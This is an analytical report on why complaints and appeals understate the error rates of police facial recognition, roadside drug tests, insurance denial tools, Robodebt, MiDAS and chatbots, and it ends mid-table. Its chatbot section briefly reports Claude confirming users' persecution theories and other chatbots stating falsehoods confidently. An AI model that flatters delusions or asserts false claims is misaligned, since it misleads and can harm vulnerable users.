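Police records provide better evidence on disclosure. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on records from departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. Police had arrested hundreds of people after facial recognition software connected them to a crime, and routinely failed to tell them about the software. Officers wrote that they had identified suspects "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told its officers not to reveal that they had used the software.

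Miami's figures are more detailed. The AI Incident Database, summarising the Post's findings, reports that the city's police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned about the technology. If that share refers to the people arrested, at most 13 of them knew. The others could hardly have challenged a match they had never heard of, so the courts did not work as a feedback channel for the software in their cases.

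These records came from departments that kept and released them, so the figures may not be typical of the country. A department that keeps no record of its searches could easily be worse.

The number of known mistakes is tiny by comparison. In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union put it at 15 people in the United States in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine as of March in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The two organisations probably use different criteria.

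Both numbers are minimums. To be counted, a wrongly arrested person has to find out that police used facial recognition, establish that police had the wrong person, and reach a lawyer or journalist who makes the case public. Someone who pleads guilty will rarely establish the mistake, and most defendants in Miami would not have found out that facial recognition was used. The Post warned in a later investigation that the eight cases it had found were "probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments don't have to disclose their use of the software (Newser, *A Growing Problem*, 2025).

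So dividing 15 by the number of arrests would give a very low figure almost unrelated to the true failure rate. Estimating that rate would require checking a set of matches selected independently of the defendants' own efforts, and none of these sources reports such a check.

### Roadside drug tests

The best-measured parallel to these AI errors comes from police drug tests. When police find a suspicious powder, many departments test it with a pouch of chemicals that costs a couple of dollars and changes colour if certain compounds are present. Some legal substances also trigger the change. Manufacturers typically instruct users to have a laboratory confirm the result.

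Field drug tests are like facial recognition in that a cheap, fallible tool implicates a suspect, who may then plead guilty before anyone checks the result. But the ground truth is much easier to get for drug tests, because a laboratory can establish with near certainty whether a powder is cocaine, even years later if the police have kept it.

Miller and colleagues surveyed police departments about the tests, starting with the two most populous cities in each state plus Washington, DC, and later expanding to ten cities per state. They phoned each department to find someone who knew its practices, then emailed the questions. Of the 93 departments that responded, 82 gave usable answers. Ten cities per state would be about 500 departments, so the usable answers cover roughly one in six. The departments that used the tests estimated that they did so in about 70% of drug arrests on average, but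 these estimates were not counts from case files.

The survey of prosecutors was much smaller, covering 18 offices. Sixteen (89%) let people plead guilty to drug possession before any laboratory test. Fifteen said a test after a plea was extremely unlikely. All 18 required laboratory confirmation before a trial.

Laboratories often skip the test as well. In a 2019 Drug Enforcement Administration survey of 146 laboratories, 67% named plea agreements as a reason police or prosecutors didn't send them samples, and 46% said they did not test samples they had received if the defendant had pleaded guilty. These are shares of laboratories, not of cases, so they can't show how many samples go untested.

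Most cases never go to trial, which weakens the argument by defenders of the tests that a wrong result does little harm because the laboratory will correct it before trial. Suppose police charge 1,000 people after positive roadside tests, and 40 of them had no drugs. If 95% of both the guilty and the innocent plead guilty before the laboratory tests their samples, it tests only the remaining 50 and finds 2 errors. The county then records an error rate of 0.2% (2 in 1,000), when the true rate is 4%.

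In some places, plea bargaining depends on skipping the laboratory test. Miller and colleagues describe a 2011 study of ten sites. At one site, prosecutors used a positive roadside test to offer a misdemeanour charge to people with less than three grams. The sample went to a laboratory only if the person refused, and the prosecutor then filed the case as a felony.

### The estimate of 30,000 people a year

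Miller and colleagues estimate that these tests falsely implicate about 30,000 people a year in the United States. They multiplied three numbers:

- 1.55 million drug arrests in a typical year, which they modelled from federal crime data for 2010 to 2019.
- 49.9%, the average share of drug arrests in which police use a colour test. This comes from their survey, counting departments that don't test as zero and leaving out those with more accurate devices.
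- 3.7%, the share of suspected drug samples in which laboratories found no controlled substance.

The first two give about 773,000 arrests, and multiplying by the third gives about 28,800 people.

The 3.7% figure is the weakest part of the argument. Miller and colleagues state that it isn't the tests' true error rate, which nobody knows. It covers everything police sent to the laboratories as suspected drugs, whether or not anyone had tested it at the roadside. If a positive roadside test is at least somewhat informative, the share of samples containing no illegal drugs should be lower than 3.7% among the positives. But the laboratories never received many of the samples from people who had pleaded guilty, and the share could be higher among those.

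The 3.7% is also a simple average of seven sources, so Wyoming counts for as much as California. The lowest figure was 1.3% and the highest 6.6%. Keeping the other two numbers fixed, the estimate changes as follows:

| Assumed share of wrong positives | Source of the share | People falsely implicated per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Wyoming, the lowest of the seven | 10,000 |
| 3.7% | Average of the seven | 28,800 |
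| 6.6% | Virginia, the highest of the seven | 51,000 |
| 15.4% | Police audit in Savannah, Georgia | 119,000 |

Of these, only the Savannah audit compared roadside results directly with laboratory results, which is the right comparison. But it included only 39 positive tests, 6 of them wrong, and nobody outside the department knows how it chose the cases. In Massachusetts prisons, the share of positive tests for synthetic cannabinoids that were wrong reached 38% in one year, so the error rate evidently depends heavily on the substance and the setting.

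The report's confidence interval mainly reflects sampling variation in the inputs, and it can't show whether the laboratories' 3.7% is a good substitute for the quantity that matters.

Some of the report's wording also goes further than its data. It states that 773,000 people a year "will be arrested based on field drug tests", but 60% of the departments that used the tests said they usually ran them after the arrest and before the charge. In those cases the test may have supported the charge, but it didn't cause the arrest. One of the report's comparisons also estimates wrongful convictions from wrongful arrests by assuming that 90% of the people falsely implicated are convicted, a figure for which the report offers no measurement.

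Roadside tests therefore probably implicate many thousands of people falsely each year, and quite possibly tens of thousands. The figure of 30,000 is a rough central guess, and anyone who quotes it should also give the assumed error rate.

### What Harris County's laboratory found

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the laboratory kept testing samples after defendants had pleaded guilty. As Miller and colleagues recount, ProPublica reported in 2016 that 212 people there had drug convictions even though the laboratory later found no controlled substance in their samples. All 212 had pleaded guilty, and 93% received jail or prison sentences. One of them, Skye Collins, accepted three years of probation a week before the laboratory tested the substance and found nothing illegal.

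In Jacksonville, Florida, the prosecutors' office sent samples for testing only after a court had set a trial date. Kena'z Edwards spent more than three months in jail there, on a bond of $178,000, before a laboratory found that his supposed cocaine was not an illegal drug. He was exonerated only because he had not pleaded guilty. If he had done so in the first week, his sample would probably have stayed in storage and his case would have looked like a correct result.

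A county with Jacksonville's policy would have discovered few, if any, of Harris County's 212 cases. It could have had as many wrongful convictions as Harris County, or more, and still reported fewer. A comparison of the two counties' records would therefore mostly reflect their laboratories' practices.

The innocent people in Harris County pleaded guilty an average of four days after arrest, compared with 22 days for people who had drugs. Miller and colleagues find this surprising. The innocent group may have pleaded sooner because they faced lesser charges and were offered shorter sentences, but the averages alone can't confirm this. A laboratory that needs a week to test a sample would have returned its results after many of them had already pleaded guilty.

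The 212 cases show that innocent people plead guilty in substantial numbers, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of samples the laboratory tested after pleas.

National exoneration data fit the same pattern. In the National Registry of Exonerations, 81% of people cleared of drug crimes had pleaded guilty, compared with 12% of those cleared of other crimes. Part of the gap arises because serious cases go to trial more often. But a guilty plea is also much easier to prove wrong when the suspected drugs can be tested, and a robbery case like Arteaga's may have no comparable evidence. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that innocent people accused of robbery rarely plead guilty.

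### Keeping a case measurable after the plea

Harris County's experience suggests a procedure for any tool that helps police find suspects: every use of the tool is logged, the police keep the evidence, and someone tests it after the case closes.

The evidence in a drug test is the substance itself, while in facial recognition it is the original footage, the image that police searched with, any edited versions, and the full list of candidates with their scores. The department that brings the case needs its own copies, which it can get by demanding the records when it requests the search. In Arteaga's case, New Jersey's prosecutors said they couldn't supply the details of the match because New York's police had made it.

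Testing after cases close should cover all of them or, where that costs too much, a random sample that includes guilty pleas. Miller and colleagues recommend blind audits of this kind. They also propose making every guilty plea in a drug case conditional on a laboratory test, so that defendants could withdraw their pleas if the test found no illegal drug. They want the condition to apply to all such pleas because prosecutors could otherwise offer better deals to defendants who gave up the test.

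No laboratory can test a facial recognition match so directly. A reviewer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the match, such as fingerprints, phone location data or a receipt from another town. An identification by an eyewitness who chose from an array built around the match isn't independent, for the reason Rouse gives. Some cases will remain unresolved, and the audit should report them as unresolved. If reviewers check 100 closed cases and find 70 correct matches, 5 wrong ones and 25 they can't settle, the error rate for those cases is between 5% and 30%. Reporting it as 5% would require assuming that every unsettled match was correct.

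The log has to include searches that found no match and searches that police didn't pursue. In Arteaga's case, the first search found no match and the second produced a suspect. A log of only the second search would make the technology look more decisive than it was. Each entry needs the software and its version, the database, the name of the person who chose a candidate, and a case number. In the Miles case, prosecutors had four pages of search results, but the New Jersey State Police found no record of a request under the defendant's name or the case number. The public defender's office told the court that it was unclear where the results had come from.

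## Insurance denials and benefit debts that people do not appeal

An insurance denial or a benefit debt can become final without the person doing anything, whereas a criminal defendant must at least enter a plea to close a case. If a patient doesn't appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, or a benefit recipient lets a government agency take a disputed debt out of a tax refund without appealing, the insurer or agency will usually have no record of a mistake.

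### Who appeals and who doesn't

Whether people appeal depends on the money at stake, the help they can get, how ill they are and whether they think they can win. A healthy person whose daughter helps with the paperwork may appeal a correct denial, while a confused hospital patient with no help may accept a wrong one. The share of appealed denials that are overturned can therefore be higher or lower than the share of all denials that were wrong.

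Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, and 100 of the denials are wrong. Doctors know the coverage rules and mostly encourage patients with strong cases to appeal, so 60 of the wrongly denied patients appeal but only 20 of the others do. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they overturn 60 of the 80 appealed denials. The overturn rate is 75%, although only 10% of all denials were wrong.

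Now suppose that half of the 1,000 patients have relatives who can handle the paperwork, and the other half are recovering from strokes on their own. The insurer wrongly denies 100 patients in the first half and 300 in the second. Among the patients with relatives, 100 appeal and 30 win. Among the stroke patients, 10 appeal and 6 win. The overturn rate is 36 out of 110, or 33%, but 400 of the 1,000 denials, or 40%, were wrong.

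KFF figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, fit the first pattern. In 2022, patients or their providers appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9%. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed about equipment, but the services differ in many other ways, so the figures can't prove this.

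### Medicare Advantage denials

In 2024, the latest year with data on the share of denials appealed, Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million decisions on requests for advance approval and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%). About 3.6 million of those denials were not appealed, and insurers reversed roughly 380,000 after appeals.

In KFF's data for 2025, insurers denied 12% of standard requests, and the overturn rate on appeal was 67%, down from 80.7% for 2024. The drop is not good evidence that first decisions improved, because the 2025 figures cover only the six largest insurers, leave out appeals of urgent requests, and weight each insurer by its enrolment. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

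More detailed figures exist for post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that follows a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers. A companion report covered two costlier kinds of care. The table takes both reports' results from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

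| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Overturned denials as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rate for denials of skilled nursing care is more than twice that for the others, but the figure in the last column is similar for all three. Neither column gives the true failure rate. For skilled nursing, that rate could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly.

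The 95% has at least three possible explanations. The inspector general takes it as a sign that some patients were at first denied care they needed, and is concerned about the denials nobody appealed. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the reports disregard denials for missing documents and other administrative reasons, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A denial for missing documents may have been reasonable until the documents arrived.

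The remaining explanation for successful appeals is the insurer's incentives. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. KFF points out that an insurer expecting few appeals may therefore prefer to give in. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials. When nearly every appeal succeeds, the outcome is little evidence of whether the original denial was wrong.

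In an earlier review that did not depend on appeals, the inspector general's staff checked a random sample of denials from June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's rules, McKnight's reported. That year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. The sample's 13% is about twice that share, but about a sixth of the overturn rate. The two measures differ somewhat, since an appeal can succeed because of new documents, but this is still the best evidence here that neither appeal figure can be used as a failure rate.

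The inspector general plans an in-depth review of a sample of post-acute case files, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, had asked for the investigation.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate is the lead plaintiff in a federal lawsuit filed in November 2023 over a tool called nH Predict.

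UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts how long the patient will need care and when they should be discharged. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement, set staff a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. Patients and doctors who asked for the tool's reports were allegedly told that the information was proprietary.

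The complaint's best-known allegation is that the tool has a "90% error rate", and Potter found posts presenting it as breaking news as late as September 2026. But the figure is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reversed. The plaintiffs offer it only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not established.

The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its footnote cites KFF's data on the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, which are a different programme. In the inspector general's data, patients and providers appealed 18% of skilled nursing denials. That rate may not apply to cases like Lokken's either, because those denials were refusals of admission, whereas his insurer cut off care he was already receiving.

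UnitedHealth denies the allegations about the error rate and the appeal rate. A spokesperson told Brown (2023) that the company does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs' overturn figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, and that someone did file appeals for Lokken. His later care remained uncovered, so those appeals evidently failed. In appeal statistics, such a case counts as a correct denial even if the denial was wrong.

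Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana also denies using the tool to make adverse coverage decisions.

A judge has dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two contract claims to continue. These depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without anyone establishing how many denials were wrong. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and what it was meant to achieve, but not its data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The court postponed deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

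The court has not yet certified the case as a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to October and required both sides to propose new dates for other steps, so the rest of the timetable may be delayed.

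### What the evidence shows about the tool itself

NaviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's data and denied 14% of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge blames algorithms, but the inspector general's summary mentions contractors' training and oversight and no algorithm. NaviHealth's higher denial rate could reflect its software, its staff, its instructions or the patients it dealt with.

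Denial rates can evidently be very high without nH Predict. According to Becker's, naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, which are among the more expensive kinds of care. UnitedHealth gave the court a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

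The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, so the timing doesn't show how much each affected the rate.

There is good evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers deny some care they should have approved, and that most of those denials go unappealed. How much nH Predict contributed is still unknown. Measuring this would require a sample of its predictions, the decisions that followed, and an independent judgement of how much care each patient needed.

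### Robodebt

Two government debt systems provide better evidence of how many wrong decisions people do not contest. Both applied fixed rules written by people and used no machine learning.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with a pilot in 2015, compared the income welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. When the fortnightly figures were missing, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

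A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no work and correctly claim benefits for the other half. The system would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight, count that amount as income in every fortnight on benefits, and issue a demand for repayment. The student could stop this by finding payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment approving the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, so nearly nine in ten had paid at least part of an unlawful debt. Some of that money came from withheld tax refunds, so payment did not always show that a person accepted the debt.

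Appeals exposed the fault early. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither challenged the ruling nor stopped averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan didn't fit the law, but, as with England's speed cameras, the warning did not reach anyone who would act on it.

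Test cases in the federal court ended the practice. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the agency recalculated her debt and dropped it, so the court no longer needed to rule. An agency can keep a faulty rule in use for years by settling each strong challenge this way. In the next case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt had no proper legal basis.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Legally, every debt that rested only on averaging was invalid, so the rate for those debts was 100%. It is much less clear how many of these people owed nothing, because some had been overpaid. In early 2017, the government acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter owed nothing after they explained their income. That figure could include only people who responded. Someone who ignored the letter was given a debt based on averaging,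 and nobody could tell from the records whether it was correct.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraud. Court records in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case brought by people accused of fraud, describe two faulty steps. MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud.

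The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment with interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when this happened, after the appeal deadline had passed.

Legal clinics began seeing the same strange accusations against many of their clients, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that year and later reviewed the old ones. It reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 findings made without any staff involvement, or 93%. It also reversed 44% of a separate, larger group of findings in which staff had played some part. The usual estimate is that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The review's main figures don't show how many had paid or missed the appeal deadline, but by 2017 the state was returning about $21 million.

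The 93% is far better evidence than the similar figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, because the agency reviewed the automatic findings whether or not anyone had appealed. For those findings, 93% is therefore close to a true failure rate. But it applies only to the accusation of fraud, and some people cleared of fraud may still have received money they weren't entitled to.

The 44% figure shows that the findings were unreliable even when staff were involved. It doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because the cases they handled may have been different to begin with.

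When a fixed rule is wrong, examining one case closely can reveal the same error in thousands of others, if someone checks where else the rule was applied. A prediction from a tool like nH Predict can be badly wrong for one patient and right for the next, so a successful appeal is much weaker evidence about other denials.

### What an operator can learn from appeals

Operators can still learn a lot from appeals if they break the figures down, starting with the share of denials that each group appeals. In the inspector general's data, insurers denied skilled nursing care to 40% of the nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11% of everyone else. If those residents also appeal less often, perhaps because many have dementia or no relative nearby, their denials would be a good place to start checking. A low appeal rate alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, since correct denials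 also go unappealed.

Analysts should separate appeal outcomes by the reason for the denial and by whether the appeal included new evidence. If most reversals come after someone supplies a missing document, the operator may need a better request form or may need to call the doctor before refusing. If reviewers reverse denials using the same file as the first reviewer, the first decision was probably wrong, or the insurer gave in to avoid outside review. KFF notes that insurers need not publish appeal outcomes by reason or by service. The agency that runs Medicare is testing how to collect service-level data this year and expects to require it from all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027.

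Making appeals easier gives some information about the people who previously did not appeal. Suppose patients in one region appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 80. The insurer then adds a one-page form, and patients appeal 300 of the next 1,000 denials and win 150. If the denials are otherwise similar, the extra 200 appeals produced 70 reversals, or 35%. That is well below the original 80%, but the old process would have missed those 70 wrong denials. The 700 denials that patients still did not appeal could have a different rate again.

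Something like this has happened nationally, though not as an experiment. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and insurers still overturned more than 80% of appealed denials every year. The additional appeals were apparently not much weaker than the earlier ones, which suggests that insurers would overturn many more denials if people appealed them. The mix of denials also changed over those years, so this is only rough evidence.

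With automatic appeals, a denial is reviewed without the patient having to file. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on a first appeal already goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Extending this to first denials would include patients who are too ill or discouraged to appeal. The overturn rate would probably be lower than it is now, partly because more weak cases would be reviewed and partly because nobody would be sending in missing records. Insurers should therefore ask the doctor for the full file before the review, or they will count some wrong denials as correct because the paperwork was incomplete.

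## Errors that users accept, fix themselves or abandon

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out it was wrong, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment knows about the refusal. Users who do notice an error can usually fix it themselves more quickly than they can report it.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter ending a lease, and the draft gives the wrong notice period.

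| What the tenant does | What a ratings button records | What else the operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the draft and sends it | Nothing, or a thumbs-up | A copied answer |
| Asks again in different words | Nothing | A second, similar request |
| Corrects the notice period by hand | Nothing | An edit, if the tenant makes it inside the product |
| Gives up or tries another chatbot | Nothing | A conversation that stops |
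| Tells the chatbot that the notice period is wrong | Nothing | A complaint in the text of the conversation |
| Clicks thumbs-down | A negative rating | The conversation, though perhaps not the reason |

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users, who described most of these reactions. The 11 experienced users often rephrased a request, restarted the conversation or tried a different model. When short of time, several accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it themselves. The five inexperienced users tended to give up, and some hadn't known that they could give feedback. The interviews show that these reactions occur, but 16 are too few to establish how common each one is.

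### How rarely people rate answers

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) shows how often developers gave explicit feedback, meaning ratings and other deliberate reports, on Google's internal coding assistant. It covers nine weeks of use by 372 randomly chosen developers who had each made more than ten requests. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and at least one turn in 2% of conversations.

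If 5% of the assistant's answers were wrong, the ratings would have captured only 12% of the errors even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on a wrong answer. Asking for ratings more often could make users less satisfied, as earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) suggests.

People give feedback in writing more often, but how much more depends on what counts as feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) and found feedback in more than half of the messages users sent later in long conversations. They counted requests such as asking the chatbot to label a chart's axis as feedback, though many people would call that the next step in the task.

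Bad answers can also get good ratings, because a user who believes a false answer has every reason to like it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to flag conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. Among rated conversations, the flagged ones received thumbs-up more often than average. People choose whether to rate, so this may not apply to all users, and the flags indicate potential harm, not confirmed harm.

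Praise has other problems. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised chatbots for complying with requests they should have refused.

App reviews are another feedback channel, but reviewers mostly write about problems they can see. *AI Healthcare Chatbots as Information Infrastructure* (Hassan, Yener and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 15,000 reviews of 59 health chatbot apps. The recurring complaints were about access and reliability, the quality of the interaction, and billing and customer support. Wrong medical advice is harder for a patient to notice than a double charge, and spotting it may take a doctor.

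### Counting failures that users don't mention

The most ambitious attempt to count unreported chatbot errors is Potts and Sudhof's study of WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept the 478,498 English conversations out of about a million. They removed immediate refusals and conversations that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

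AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models tagged each conversation using a fixed list of 50 signals about the chatbot (such as a factual error) and 13 about the user (such as a correction). Then one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, read a short report of the tags, without seeing the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

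Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. Users reacted to the failure in 12% of these and gave no overt sign of a problem in 79%. In the other 9%, which Potts and Sudhof call mixed, users caught some problems and missed others.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into types. The first three below are by far the most common. The examples are hypothetical unless they mention a real conversation.

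- The walkaway: the user leaves without getting what they needed and without saying so. Someone asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, gets general advice about formulas, and never writes again.
- The silent mismatch: the answer is plausible but addresses a different goal. Someone asks how to cancel a subscription and gets a clear explanation of how to pause it.
- The confidence trap: the chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it. In one WildChat conversation, the chatbot named Baltimore as the large US city with the most gun murders in 2019.
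- The contradiction unravel: the chatbot contradicts itself without acknowledging it. In the same conversation, it later gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago.
- The drift: the conversation loses its connection to the user's goal. A request to shorten an email turns into advice on office etiquette.
- The death spiral: the user keeps correcting the chatbot and gets much the same answer. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, quotes a WildChat user who asked for an Acer laptop's support page, received one wrong link after another, and finally wrote, "I have to find it myself."
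- The partial recovery: the chatbot or the user notices a failure, but the correction fixes only part of it. A recipe loses the nuts that the user can't eat but keeps the almond milk.

An eighth category, for failures that fit none of these, covers only ten conversations. As the Acer example shows, a user can object loudly and still leave no rating.

### How far to trust the 79%

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Almost any failure there counts as invisible, because the user had no later message in which to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. If every failure in a one-message conversation was invisible, about 58% of all failures must have happened there to explain the difference between the overall share and 50%.

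An operator who wants to know what share of failures it would miss by waiting for users to object should use the 79% figure, because users who leave after one message don't object either. The 50% figure is better evidence of whether users object when they continue the conversation.

A bigger problem is that nobody established ground truth for the labels. Potts and Sudhof developed their categories by reading conversations, including a set of 100 that they both reviewed. But their main test of the final labels compares Opus's labels with those of another model, GPT-5.4, rather than with labels that people had checked. The two models agreed on 94% of labels when both read the report of tags, and on 86% when both read the conversations. The higher agreement isn't surprising, since mistakes in the report would affect both models' labels.

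The models' agreement on individual signals is more worrying. Potts and Sudhof measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user corrected the chatbot, but only 0.49 for whether the chatbot made a factual error.

Wrongly labelled failures make the invisible share look too high. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations really fail, and users object in 10 of them. The labelling model finds all 20 but also marks 20 good conversations as failures. Nearly all of those extra 20 will look invisible, because satisfied users don't complain. If all of them do, the study will report that 30 of 40 failures (75%) were invisible, when the true share was 50%. The walkaway category is especially prone to this error, because a person who got a good answer also leaves without saying anything.

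Labelling models can miss failures too, particularly when only the user knows what was wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and had models revise the answers, once with the complaint and once without it. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a judging model preferred the fixed answer in 34% of cases for one revising model and 54% for the other.

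Those two percentages have their own weakness, because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed poorly with human labels on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). In a parallel test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so they knew what a correct fix looked like. Agreement with people was much better in that test, at 0.81, but the judge still chose the unfixed answer or a tie in 45% of cases when the stronger model did the revising.

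Changing the labelling model made little difference to the share of invisible failures. An earlier version of Potts and Sudhof's paper, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported a share of 78% overall and 54.7% in longer conversations. When they repeated the labelling with Opus 4.6, the mix of failure types stayed much the same. GPT-5.2 put far more failures in the unexplained category, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to the model assigning fewer tags. These repeats used the same basic approach, so they can't reveal a mistake in it.

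Potts and Sudhof tested newer models on 2,000 one-message conversations, and failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. This is evidence that models improved, though Opus graded its own answers in some cases. The test can't show whether today's users notice more failures, because no user saw the new answers and so none could object to them.

The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If one-message conversations failed at that rate throughout the sample, about 98% of the longer ones would have to contain a failure for the total to reach 63%. Perhaps the 2,000 conversations were unusual. Either way, it would be a mistake to quote 63% as the failure rate of chatbots, even those of 2023. The finding that users stay silent about a large share of failures is much safer, because it would hold even if many of the labels were wrong.

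### Why complaint rates can't rank products or users

Some people notice and object to errors far more than others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from a larger version of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully the user worked with the AI in each conversation, on four levels from minimal to high.

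The study left out two odd groups of conversations that would have distorted the results: 4,335 uses of a popular prompt for the image generator Midjourney, and 1,654 conversations that apparently came from someone running a bot in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. That left 20,969 conversations. The last two rows of the table are the study's failure rates multiplied by its shares of visible and invisible failures.

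| | Minimal skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
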